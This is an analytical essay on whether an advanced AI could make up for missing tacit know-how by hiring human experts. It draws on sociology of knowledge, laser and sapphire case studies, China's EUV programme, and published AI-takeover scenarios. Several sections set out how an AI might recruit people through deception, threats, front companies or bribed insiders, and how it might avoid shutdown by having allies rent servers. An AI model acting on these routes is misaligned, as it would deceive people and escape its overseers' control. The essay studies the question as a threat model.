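# Could an AI close its gaps in practical know-how quickly by hiring human experts?

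## The question and the ideas it depends on

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that a person uses but has not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, manuals, drawings, code and data. An advanced AI might have nearly all the codified knowledge in a field and still lack the tacit knowledge it would need to build or run anything physical. People who write scenarios about advanced AI disagree about how long this gap would delay it. A common argument is that the gap would hardly matter, because an AI with money could hire or corrupt people who have the skill.

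Suppose an AI has the complete design for a machine tool, such as a heavy lathe or mill that cuts metal parts for other machines. The design includes every drawing and tolerance, the alloy for each casting, and the control software. The AI also has a budget and an empty workshop, but nobody working for it has ever built such a machine.

One job in the assembly is to finish the slideways, the long surfaces on which the moving parts travel. Modern Machine Shop's *The Art and Science of Hand-Scraping Ways on CNC Machine Tools* describes how a fitter does this by hand. The fitter coats the upper casting with blue dye, rests it on the way beneath and checks the imprint to see where they touch. Then the fitter pushes a flat-edged scraper, an inch wide or less, across the surface, putting body weight behind each stroke. The aim is about eight points of contact per square inch, with slight hollows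 between them to hold oil, because two perfectly flat surfaces squeeze the oil out and seize. The AI has read all this but still lacks the sense of where to scrape and how much metal to take off, which takes years of experience, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Scrape to the point*.

The AI could also sometimes change the design so that it doesn't need to hire an expert. Modern Machine Shop reports that many manufacturers have given up scraping. Some cut oil grooves into flat surfaces instead, and others screw on precision rails that the owner replaces when they wear. When a design change can't remove the need for the skill, how quickly experts could help the AI depends largely on what kind of knowledge it is missing.

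### What experts know and cannot say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), was that we can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot say how. The right tool can draw out some of this knowledge when a direct question cannot. With a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, a witness can assemble a likeness by matching each piece against a memory that he or she could not have described.

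In a 1962 paper, Polanyi explained why asking experts directly for what they know fails. We know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A person hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feeling in the palm. If attention shifts to what we rely on, performance suffers, as when a pianist starts to think about his fingers and falters. We can report what we attend to, but we are unsure or ignorant of what we rely on. An AI that hired a fitter and asked for a full account of scraping would therefore get much of what the trade manuals already contain.

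An AI may learn more from observing experts at work than from asking them to explain what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a set of exchanges in which novice and expert tutors replied to schoolchildren's mistakes in mathematics. The model worked out the steps behind the experts' replies and wrote them down as guidance. Novices who received this guidance closed more of the gap to the experts than novices who received the steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Tutoring was a favourable case because the replies were written, so the record captured the whole performance. A written record of a manual skill such as scraping would leave out how hard the hand presses.

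### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thought Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. The division is useful here because whether one hired person could supply the knowledge depends on which kind it is.

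Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that you need telling. Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, an essay on AI and the labour market, adds that some things are not worth writing down because so few people would ever need them. Serôdio's example of secrecy is Chartreuse, a liqueur that Carthusian monks make from 130 plants. Only two monks know the whole recipe at any time, and the order never lets them travel together. When the French government seized the distillery in 1903, a commercial firm tried to copy the drink by chemical analysis, and its customers rejected the result. Either monk could have told the firm the recipe. Relational knowledge makes the best case for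 hiring because one person can supply it.

Even so, people share relational knowledge slowly. Collins says that people can make it explicit "at least a bit at a time", and that until they do, a learner has to spend time with the person who has it. For example, a fitter may know that castings from a certain foundry tend to warp after machining, but not mention it until one warps.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and scraping metal surfaces by hand is another. A hired fitter can apply this knowledge on the first morning, but teaching it is slow. Nikon's *Scraping* puts the time to master the craft at ten years or more. Yet Collins holds that somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, and Nikon offers some support. Its laser machine measured a surface that an artisan had scraped and reproduced the shape on a cast-iron plate with sub-micron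 precision. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and the machine copied a finished pattern, whereas fitting two slightly irregular castings to each other requires new decisions about where to cut. Still, Nikon needed only a finished surface to measure from the artisan, and an AI employer could look for similar shortcuts.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person has it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the work, but it cannot judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Collins thinks nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might prove him wrong. Designers of AI memory systems have adopted the same limits. *Hivemind* (2026), a scheme in which AI agents pass on what they learn from the employees they work with, aims to capture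 only relational knowledge and treats bodily and collective knowledge as out of reach.

One recruit can supply part of what a group knows, and more than the word "collective" suggests, because a person brings a trade's standards along much as a speaker brings a language. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their methods. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations, but all of them declined to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because of a tacit sense of its style. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists build such judgment mainly by talking in closed groups, and that language models, which learn from written text, currently lack access to that talk. An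 AI that employed one of those physicists could ask whether a paper is worth following up, for as long as the physicist keeps taking part in those conversations.

A second kind of group knowledge stays behind when any one person leaves. Serôdio writes that when a chipmaker opens a new plant with the same equipment and written procedures as an old one, the share of usable chips can at first be tens of percentage points lower. His essay gives no data for this figure. He attributes the difference to the engineers' feel for what a pattern of defects means, which is spread across teams and routines. He thinks a competitor cannot hire this knowledge away "because no single person holds it". If he is right about the cause, the obvious remedy is to hire the team, which is a much larger undertaking than hiring an expert.

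Collins insists that all three kinds usually occur together in real skills. The fitter has some of each: a few facts nobody has asked for, a trained arm, and the trade's standard for a good surface.

### What the employer already has to know

Hiring experts helps only if the employer can use what they know. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave this ability its name and defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They cite an experiment in which students who had first learned the programming language Pascal later learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

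An advanced AI would start with more codified knowledge than any firm. It would know the fitter's vocabulary and could probably work out the physics behind an odd habit. But Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity also lies in the links between people, including their awareness of who knows what and who can help with which problem. A well-informed go-between is not enough if the people that person informs lack the background to understand. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because much of the knowledge needed for new products and processes is particular to one firm and so "cannot be bought and quickly integrated". They cited earlier research that found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff, especially in process and product development.

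It is uncertain how far this applies to an AI. Cohen and Levinthal support their point about hiring with argument, while the data they analyse are about research spending. They also had in mind established firms, where a newcomer has to learn existing products and routines. An expert hired into an empty workshop would have no routines to learn, but also no colleagues to explain how things work. Their remark that a firm needs some absorptive capacity before it can judge what that capacity is worth applies more directly. An AI that has never seen a slideway finished may struggle to tell from an interview whether a fitter scrapes well.

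### Using a skill and learning it

All of that assumes the employer wants to learn the expert's skill, which it often does not need to do. An employer can use a skill without acquiring it by having the expert do the work, whereas learning the skill means being able to do or direct the work afterwards without the expert. Most firms rely mainly on using skills. Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, treats knowledge as something that resides in individuals, and the firm as an institution for combining and applying it. Grant and Baden-Fuller (2004), in *A Knowledge Accessing Theory of Strategic Alliances*, extended the idea to partnerships between companies, arguing that their main advantage lies in "accessing rather than acquiring knowledge". Six years later, Al Laham (2010), studying alliances in biotechnology, noted that nobody had still specifically tested whether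 gaining access to knowledge and transferring it have different results.

The distinction greatly helps the argument that an AI could hire experts. To get a lathe made, an AI needs someone to scrape the slideways and someone it trusts to judge whether they are good. It doesn't have to understand scraping itself, any more than the owner of a machine-tool company does.

Hiring experts leaves the AI dependent on them. A fitter can fall ill, resign or start asking what the machine is for, and the tenth machine needs the fitter as much as the first did. This matters because production, which is repeated output at useful quality and volume, requires much more than a prototype, a device that works once under expert care. A few hired experts may be enough for a prototype, but for production the employer must hire many more, or learn enough to train others or automate the work.

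### Three forms of recruitment

"Hiring" can mean several arrangements, and what an AI would gain from them differs greatly. The easiest is open employment in a cooperative economy, where the AI, or a company that runs it, advertises for staff who know what they are joining, and suppliers, banks and governments deal with it normally. It can then recruit a whole team, buy the firm the team works for, or pay experienced workers to train new ones.

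A front company is an ordinary-looking business whose staff do not know that an AI is in charge. It can still advertise, pay well and order castings. But it has to explain why nobody meets its managers, and it may not be able to disclose its purpose. Each additional employee or supplier is another person who might become suspicious. This secrecy most hinders the transfer of relational knowledge, because people volunteer what they think you need, and they can only guess what that is if they know what you are doing.

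Suborning someone means using payment, deceit or pressure to get them to betray an employer or break the law. A suborned insider keeps their job and their access to colleagues and equipment, so they can answer questions or copy files. The AI can get secrets and unwritten facts this way. It mostly can't use the insider's physical skills, because the insider is still at the employer's workplace, except when they can briefly divert the employer's machines to the AI's work.

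A recruit who does change jobs usually leaves behind the team, the equipment, the suppliers and the trust of colleagues. The fitter's old workshop had a machinist who knew how much metal to leave for scraping, and a foundry that took complaints seriously. An AI can buy equipment, given time for delivery, but trust is harder to get. Collins and Thorne count email and text messages as a continuation of expert conversation only once the parties have got to know each other in person, which is a problem for an AI that can't meet people face to face.

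### Two tests

Recruitment closes the gap "quickly" if it does so in months rather than years, and "substantially" if it removes at least half of the delay in reaching a working physical capability. A working physical capability means being able to make or operate something reliably, not just design it or get it to run once.

Recruitment can meet the first test and still fail the second. Suppose the AI would need four years to make good machine tools with inexperienced staff, and it finds two excellent fitters within three months. If producing the castings, setting up the workshop and correcting early faults still take three years in total, the fitters have saved one of the four years. The remaining time lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines a project's shortest possible duration. A new employee shortens that chain only where a lack of skill made a step slow.

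## The arguments for and against hiring as a shortcut

The best-known arguments that an AI could make up for a lack of practical skill by hiring people come from writers on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. These writers mainly wanted to show that an AI without a body could still act in the world, and they said little about tacit knowledge. The jobs they gave the hired people range from mixing ingredients to staffing whole industries, so some of their scenarios depend on skill much more than others.

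### What the hired people would do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the shortest version of the argument for hiring as a shortcut in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines an AI far more intelligent than any human, with access to the internet. It emails designs to firms that make biological molecules to order, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds more advanced machinery, after which the AI needs no human help.

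The helper in this story contributes almost no skill, because the AI has put all the difficulty into the design. A machine-tool maker does something similar on a small scale when it replaces a scraped slideway with a rail that screws on. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would probably find something better. He adds that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that they say so less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein shapes.

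AlphaFold 2, however, learned from a large public record of known protein structures, and no such record exists for working microscopic factories. The AI would have to get a new kind of machine right with very few trials. If the first mixture failed, the AI would need someone at the bench who could tell why, which an unskilled helper couldn't do.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AIs that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He didn't assume superhuman intelligence, and the AIs' advantage is in their numbers. He used cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to train it. That is more than a thousand times the number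 of people who work at Intel or Google. The copies could make money by trading or inventing things, but humans could still switch off their servers.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit people largely to solve that problem. They win allies by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and give them inventions and instructions for making money. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, which makes it hard for the authorities to see who is in control. On that property the AIs can run more copies and eventually build factories and robots. At first the allies contribute a legal identity and a signature, which millions of people could supply. Skill becomes important when the factories have to work. It would matter less in Karnofsky's default case, where companies have already installed AIs throughout the economy, because those AIs might control plants that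 experienced people had built and debugged.

Human workers have a much larger part in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in stages, starting with "AI-directed human labour". This stage comes before fully robotic factories because it requires better thinking but no better robots. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise each of them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects, adjusting plans as events unfolded. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold before human limits prevented further gains, though they describe the note as rough.

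Part of that estimate comes from the gap between average workers and the best ones. AI direction can close the gap where the best workers do better because they know what to do next or work in better-organised firms, but it can do less where their advantage is manual skill. A camera would let the AI tell a novice fitter that he was scraping the wrong spot, but the novice would still have to learn how hard to push. Davidson and Hadshar also expect office workers to move into manual jobs as AI takes over their old ones, and nearly all of those workers would be novices.

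The cameras might matter more for what the AI learns. According to Davidson and Hadshar, one reason physical work will be automated later than office work is that data about it is expensive to gather. Workers wearing cameras would produce that data every day, so an AI that at first relied on their skills might learn those skills from the recordings.

Companies already use manufacturing skill that they don't have. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, gave the example of Nvidia in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023). Nvidia designs AI chips and sends files of instructions to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the chips. An AI that operated openly could likewise order anything that an existing factory can already make. But TSMC has more than 70,000 employees and relies on equipment from companies such as ASML. Nvidia is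 paying for the output of that whole organisation, which is far more than a few former TSMC specialists could offer.

### Factories, materials and tests

In 2022 James Fodor criticised the takeover scenarios of Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra. He objected that a new technology needs much more than clever people, including precision factories, particular raw materials, experimental data, repeated testing, and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. He argued that people hired online could not build a microscopic factory from nothing in a few months, however advanced the AI in charge. He pointed out that Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and that the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out.

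These examples are good evidence that hiring can leave half of a delay in place, because the companies already employed experts and still took that long. They are weaker evidence of how long such work has to take, because governments revise their requirements and spread their spending over many budgets, and a single determined builder might do neither. Both products are also far more complicated than a lathe.

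One reader replied to Fodor that intelligence can partly replace experiment, and the reverse. The reader compared a superintelligence to a speedrunner, who tries to finish a video game as fast as possible and easily beats players who are merely good. A superintelligence could start with a million hypotheses that fit all the known evidence, then choose the experiments that would eliminate them fastest. It would also need only one powerful technology for which thinking could replace most of the trials. The reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fodor might say three to ten years. Those ranges overlap, so the two may have disagreed more about whether to take the very fast cases seriously than about the likely time.

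The comparison with speedrunners has a weakness. Speedrunners become fast by playing the same game over and over, so their speed itself comes from learning by doing. They can replay the game at almost no expense, but when an AI makes something new in a workshop, each attempt uses up materials and takes days.

Readers of *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, had a similar argument. One side argued that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. If a supplier gave the wrong specification for a part, the real rocket would fail even though the simulated one flew. On the other side, a reader pointed out that engineers don't build trial skyscrapers, because their models are good enough to get the first one right.

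Both points are sound, and which one applies depends mostly on how new the product is. Engineers know how steel and concrete behave because they have thousands of earlier buildings to learn from, and they can hire contractors who have put up towers before. An AI that wanted to copy a known product could likewise skip many trials with the help of experienced staff. If it wanted to build a new kind of machine, nobody it hired would have made one before. Hiring should therefore save more time on a heavy lathe than on Yudkowsky's microscopic factory.

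An AI might also avoid the hardest manufacturing skills by accepting a less efficient process. In another online exchange, one participant suggested that an AI could build a much simpler chip industry than today's, which competition has optimised for cost. The most advanced chipmakers print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Electron-beam machines, which draw the patterns instead, are far slower but much easier to make, so an AI that didn't care about cost could fill warehouses with them. The participant accepted, though, that AIs would need a long time before they could run a chip supply chain by themselves. The other participant thought that any technology for doing without long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments, and that an AI that damaged the human economy in the meantime would soon lose its electricity.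 An AI that relies on hired people also relies on the society that feeds, trains and supplies them.

### Getting people to cooperate

Fodor's other main objection was about leading and managing people. He doubted that an AI could use text or video to inspire the loyalty that leaders such as Napoleon won through personal presence, speaking ability and a record of success. If it used a human front man, the staff would be loyal to him, and the AI would depend on him to keep them. If it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts. He also questioned how an AI would acquire the social skills to manage large numbers of people, which humans take years to learn.

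The reader who had brought up speedrunners answered that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne. Some lost their power when the official ruler stopped listening, and others kept it. An AI might also attract followers directly, as a Google chatbot did with Blake Lemoine, the engineer who came to believe it was sentient. An AI would learn social skills from reading the internet and talking to millions of people. Fodor's doubt about this last point now looks weak for conversation, since chatbots talk fluently with people all day, but running a workforce for months requires other skills too.

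Most jobs also don't require loyalty. A fitter will scrape slideways for a good wage without believing in the company. An employer needs loyalty when the work is illegal or dangerous, or when the staff might object to its purpose if they found out. Fodor's objection therefore has little force against an AI that employs people openly, but it is a strong objection to one that induces them to break the law. It would also apply to a front company once the staff began to suspect its purpose. Another of Fodor's readers thought he had overstated the difficulty of speeding up science, but agreed that it would be hard to develop a major new technology in secret.

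Lee objects that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important cognitive tasks, and that one kind of knowledge can't substitute for another. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases. A reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading those people to help. The reply was that an AI could do this, but not much faster than a human could, because the knowledge is scattered in small pieces across an organisation or an industry and some of it is tacit. If a stranger started asking many employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would also probably notice and tell its staff not to answer.

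Another reader had less confidence in companies' vigilance, since large organisations regularly fall for phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into handing over a password or opening a harmful file. But phishing needs only one person to make one mistake, while learning a trade's know-how takes many long conversations with people who have time to grow suspicious. The success of phishing is therefore better evidence that an AI could steal files than that it could acquire a skill.

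The same discussion raised the problem of trust. People are easier to persuade when they know the speaker, and easier in person than in writing. An AI starts with no personal contacts. It could hire a well-connected recruiter with twenty years in the trade, but it would then depend on the recruiter in much the way Fodor described.

### What an AI could absorb from experts

Lee gives too little support for the claim that an AI would gather expertise no faster than a human, because an AI would differ from a human employer in several ways that affect its absorptive capacity. One is the breadth of what it already knows. As Shulman points out, training on the internet and vast numbers of books gives large models a far broader education than any person has. Cohen and Levinthal's students learned LISP faster because they knew Pascal, and an AI would already know something closely related to almost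 any subject. If a fitter mentioned that castings from one foundry tend to warp, the AI could immediately connect this with the stresses that build up as metal cools, and ask how long the foundry leaves its castings to rest.

Broad reading helps less with knowledge specific to one place. Someone who has learned to plan a town in Leeds can't simply do the same job in Bristol, and an AI that understands castings in general still has to learn about a particular foundry. The AI would have the advantage of knowing what to ask, but it would still need someone who knows the answer.

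An AI could also run many copies of itself and have one work with each employee. Shulman notes that a copy can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person. Because the copies share a background, they would avoid the problem Cohen and Levinthal describe, in which a go-between's colleagues can't follow what he tells them. The AI would still have this problem with its human staff, because a copy that had understood the fitter would still have to explain the point to a machinist.

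The copies would also have to work well together. *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that he assumes this at the start. A million copies would need some organisation, just as a manager with a million new staff would have to divide up the work and decide who reported to whom before they were much use.

With enough copies, an AI could question hundreds of experts at once and compare their answers. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over competing hypotheses. Perfectly reliable answers to twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could therefore pick out one explanation from about a million equally likely ones. That is much faster than people normally learn, but real experts are sometimes wrong, often in the same way.

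Suppose an AI asks *n* fitters how much metal to leave on a casting for scraping, and averages their answers. If each answer has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two fitters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

When the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 answers cuts the typical error to a tenth of one fitter's. When ρ is 0.5, perhaps because the fitters all trained in the same tradition, the typical error falls only to about 71% of one fitter's. Asking a million fitters would barely improve on that. The AI would have to scrape some castings and measure them to find the mistake that the whole trade shares.

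Pooling experts' answers works better for relational knowledge, the facts that people could state but haven't. Each expert may know about a fault or a supplier that the others have never come across, so each interview can add new facts rather than another estimate of the same number. The AI could also ask several fitters to assess a candidate's work, which would help it choose whom to hire.

Lacking a body is a more serious handicap than lacking information. Shulman describes how an AI could teach itself to program by writing problems, attempting them and running the code against tests. It could do this an enormous number of times and get each result almost immediately. In scraping, however, each attempt requires a person, a casting and hours of work. The AI can't try the stroke itself to discover which part of the fitter's explanation it misunderstood. Shulman says of AI progress in general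 that when a process needs inputs the AIs can't supply, those inputs eventually become the bottleneck, and in a workshop, practice on real metal is such an input.

Today's agents also have trouble carrying what they learn from one task to the next. If developers overcome that, one copy could pass what it learned to all the others with almost no effort, whereas each human fitter has to spend years learning the craft. But this would apply only to what the AI itself knows. If people still had to do the manual work, each new worker would need training.

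Finally, the AI would depend heavily on what people told it. Besides the limits Polanyi described, experts may have reasons to withhold or distort what they know. A fitter who teaches an employer to do without fitters would lose their job, and an insider bribed for secrets has a motive to exaggerate them. To counter this, the AI could pay for results, check one account against another, and use recordings like those Davidson and Hadshar propose.

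An AI could probably collect a trade's unwritten facts much faster than a human manager could. It would have a smaller advantage in teaching physical skills, because the learner's practice takes most of the time.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Fodor accepts that greater intelligence would help, and Davidson and Hadshar note that a new factory currently takes one to two years to build. They disagree about how much of the delay comes from missing skill and how much of that skill an employer gains by hiring someone. These disagreements lead them to expect different observable outcomes.

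| What to observe | If hiring is a good shortcut | If it is a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Past projects that recruited experienced specialists | They reached reliable production much sooner than similar projects without such recruits | They still took years, because of equipment, materials and testing |
| Experts who change employer | They soon perform as well as before, even when they move alone | They perform worse for years unless colleagues move with them |
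| Novices who do laboratory work with AI guidance | They come close to experienced workers at the bench | They plan better but still fail at the steps that need practice |
| AI systems that learn from paid experts | They can handle new practical problems that the experts didn't cover | They improve mainly at the kinds of task that the experts wrote down |
| AI agents that employ people | They run long projects and notice bad work | They lose track, or need a human manager to rescue them |
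| Skilled people who receive an offer from an AI or an unknown employer | Enough of them accept for ordinary pay | The scarcest specialists refuse, or ask questions that expose the employer |

Evidence from human employers needs some adjustment before it applies to an AI. If a past project was slow because its managers couldn't understand what their recruits told them, an AI might have done better, but it would still have had to wait for a furnace that took two years to arrive.

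## Case studies of know-how carried by recruited people

Scientists, companies and governments have often tried to copy a difficult technology by visiting, hiring or capturing people who had mastered it. The most detailed records come from physics laboratories, because a sociologist could interview both sides and watch some of the work. Chipmaking and nuclear programmes are closer in scale to what an AI might attempt, but outsiders know about them mostly from anonymous sources or accounts that appeared decades later. In nearly every case, the result depended on both whom the host recruited and what it already had.

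### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had run the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were still trying, and at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

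Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. One of the Canadians said that a published article always proves that its authors have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had learned from others through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a time. The other eight needed only visits and calls.

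An AI can make telephone calls and pay for visits, so it might not need to hire many people outright. But it would have trouble as a go-between for builders and its own staff. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and he concluded that nobody could pass on the skill without having practised it. An AI that interviewed a builder and then instructed its staff would be in much the same position. It could ask more questions than those go-betweens did and would forget nothing, but bringing the builder into the workshop would be safer.

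Part of the trouble was that successful builders didn't know which features of their lasers mattered. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put it on the bench because it was heavy, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. An AI might have avoided this mistake, since textbooks explain why a long lead slows a pulse of current.

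Experts could also cause delays with bad advice. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000. An AI that talked to all these laboratories could have learned much sooner that roughly shaped electrodes were good enough.

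The British laboratories were competing, so they didn't talk freely to each other. They rarely refused a visit, but they told visitors only what they asked about. One scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Personal ties made people more open. In eleven of the twelve transfers, the two sides had already exchanged other information or knew each other, directly or through others. The twelfth began with a letter and looked fragile until the learners placed students at the source laboratory. An AI would usually have to start with a letter too, but it could offer a salary, whereas these scientists were asking for favours.

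The learners' own experience also mattered. Laboratories with relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. A British defence laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians did, apparently by their own method. Laboratories that good could have managed without recruits, though they might have taken a little longer.

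### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Collins later followed a case in which the learners failed for much longer. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves need mirrors made of a material that keeps ringing for a long time after something sets it vibrating. They measure this with a number called the quality factor, or *Q*. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, and its vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in τ seconds, then

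*Q* = π × *f* × τ.

When a crystal vibrates 40,000 times a second, the vibration takes about 53 minutes to fade to about 37% of its starting amplitude if the crystal's *Q* is 400 million, and less than seven minutes if it is 50 million.

A team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported quality factors (Q) of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about twenty years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried. Some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian figures or suspected that the Russians had special crystals. Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in summer 1998. A Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q.

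The Glasgow group was nevertheless convinced that the Russians were right. Its leader had watched Checkhov correctly predict which adjustments would help and which would make things worse. The group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, but measured nothing above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had told them, and they still believed him. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of about 90 hours' work, the group measured a value above 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

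Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group was mundane. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and the experimenter has to keep its energy from leaking away through the thread. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the group had used piano wire, and he made the loop very short. He did trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the usual two and a half hours of pumping. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, though some of the Glasgow physicists had the wrong kind of skin for the second method. Above all, he kept making tiny changes for days after the others would have accepted the result.

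Several of these details were already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film such as pork fat and included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. A reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. An AI could treat every such detail as potentially important, but it would then have a lot to test. Ten details with two options each give 1,024 combinations, which would take almost a year to try at three runs a day. Well-planned experiments would need far fewer runs if the details had independent effects, but in this experiment the best clamp depended on the thread.

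The sapphire case is good evidence that hiring can be a shortcut. About three weeks of shared work, spread over a year, gave the Glasgow group a skill it could then use without the expert. But the group already had its own laboratory and years of experience with similar measurements, and it wanted one good measurement, not a product. It might also have succeeded alone eventually. An Australian group reported a high value in July 1999 using tungsten wire, and Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge.

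Collins also suggested that scientists could make such visits less necessary by reporting how many attempts a measurement took the first time and how many it still takes. A learner who knew that success usually needs a hundred runs wouldn't give up after twenty. An AI could ask the experts it hires for the same information, which would help it tell a slow project from a hopeless one.

### China's extreme-ultraviolet machine

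China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is much closer to the problem an AI would face. EUV machines print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML has sold them. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let ASML sell one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. This account comes from anonymous sources. Asia Times noted that a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party attacked the report but didn't deny that the laboratory existed.

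Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. China had begun a drive to recruit chip specialists from abroad in 2019. According to Reuters, signing bonuses started at about $420,000 to $700,000, and recruits could get help buying a home. Recently retired engineers born in China were especially attractive because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties to hold them back. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters' sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

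Reuters lists Lin Nan, who worked on light sources at ASML until 2021, among the recruits. His later work in Shanghai shows that a recruit can do more than reproduce a former employer's methods. ASML makes EUV light by firing carbon-dioxide lasers at drops of molten tin. Lin's team used solid-state lasers, which Chinese industry already makes in quantity. In December 2024 the team reported converting 3.42% of the laser energy into EUV light, compared with about 5.5% for commercial use. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin has any connection to the Shenzhen laboratory.

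ASML's veterans could not supply all the know-how needed, because ASML itself doesn't know how to make many of the parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, each of which takes months. According to Reuters' sources, the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because it lacks comparable optics. An institute in Changchun helped get the prototype running, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) point out in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. An employer that hired only from ASML would lack the suppliers' know-how.

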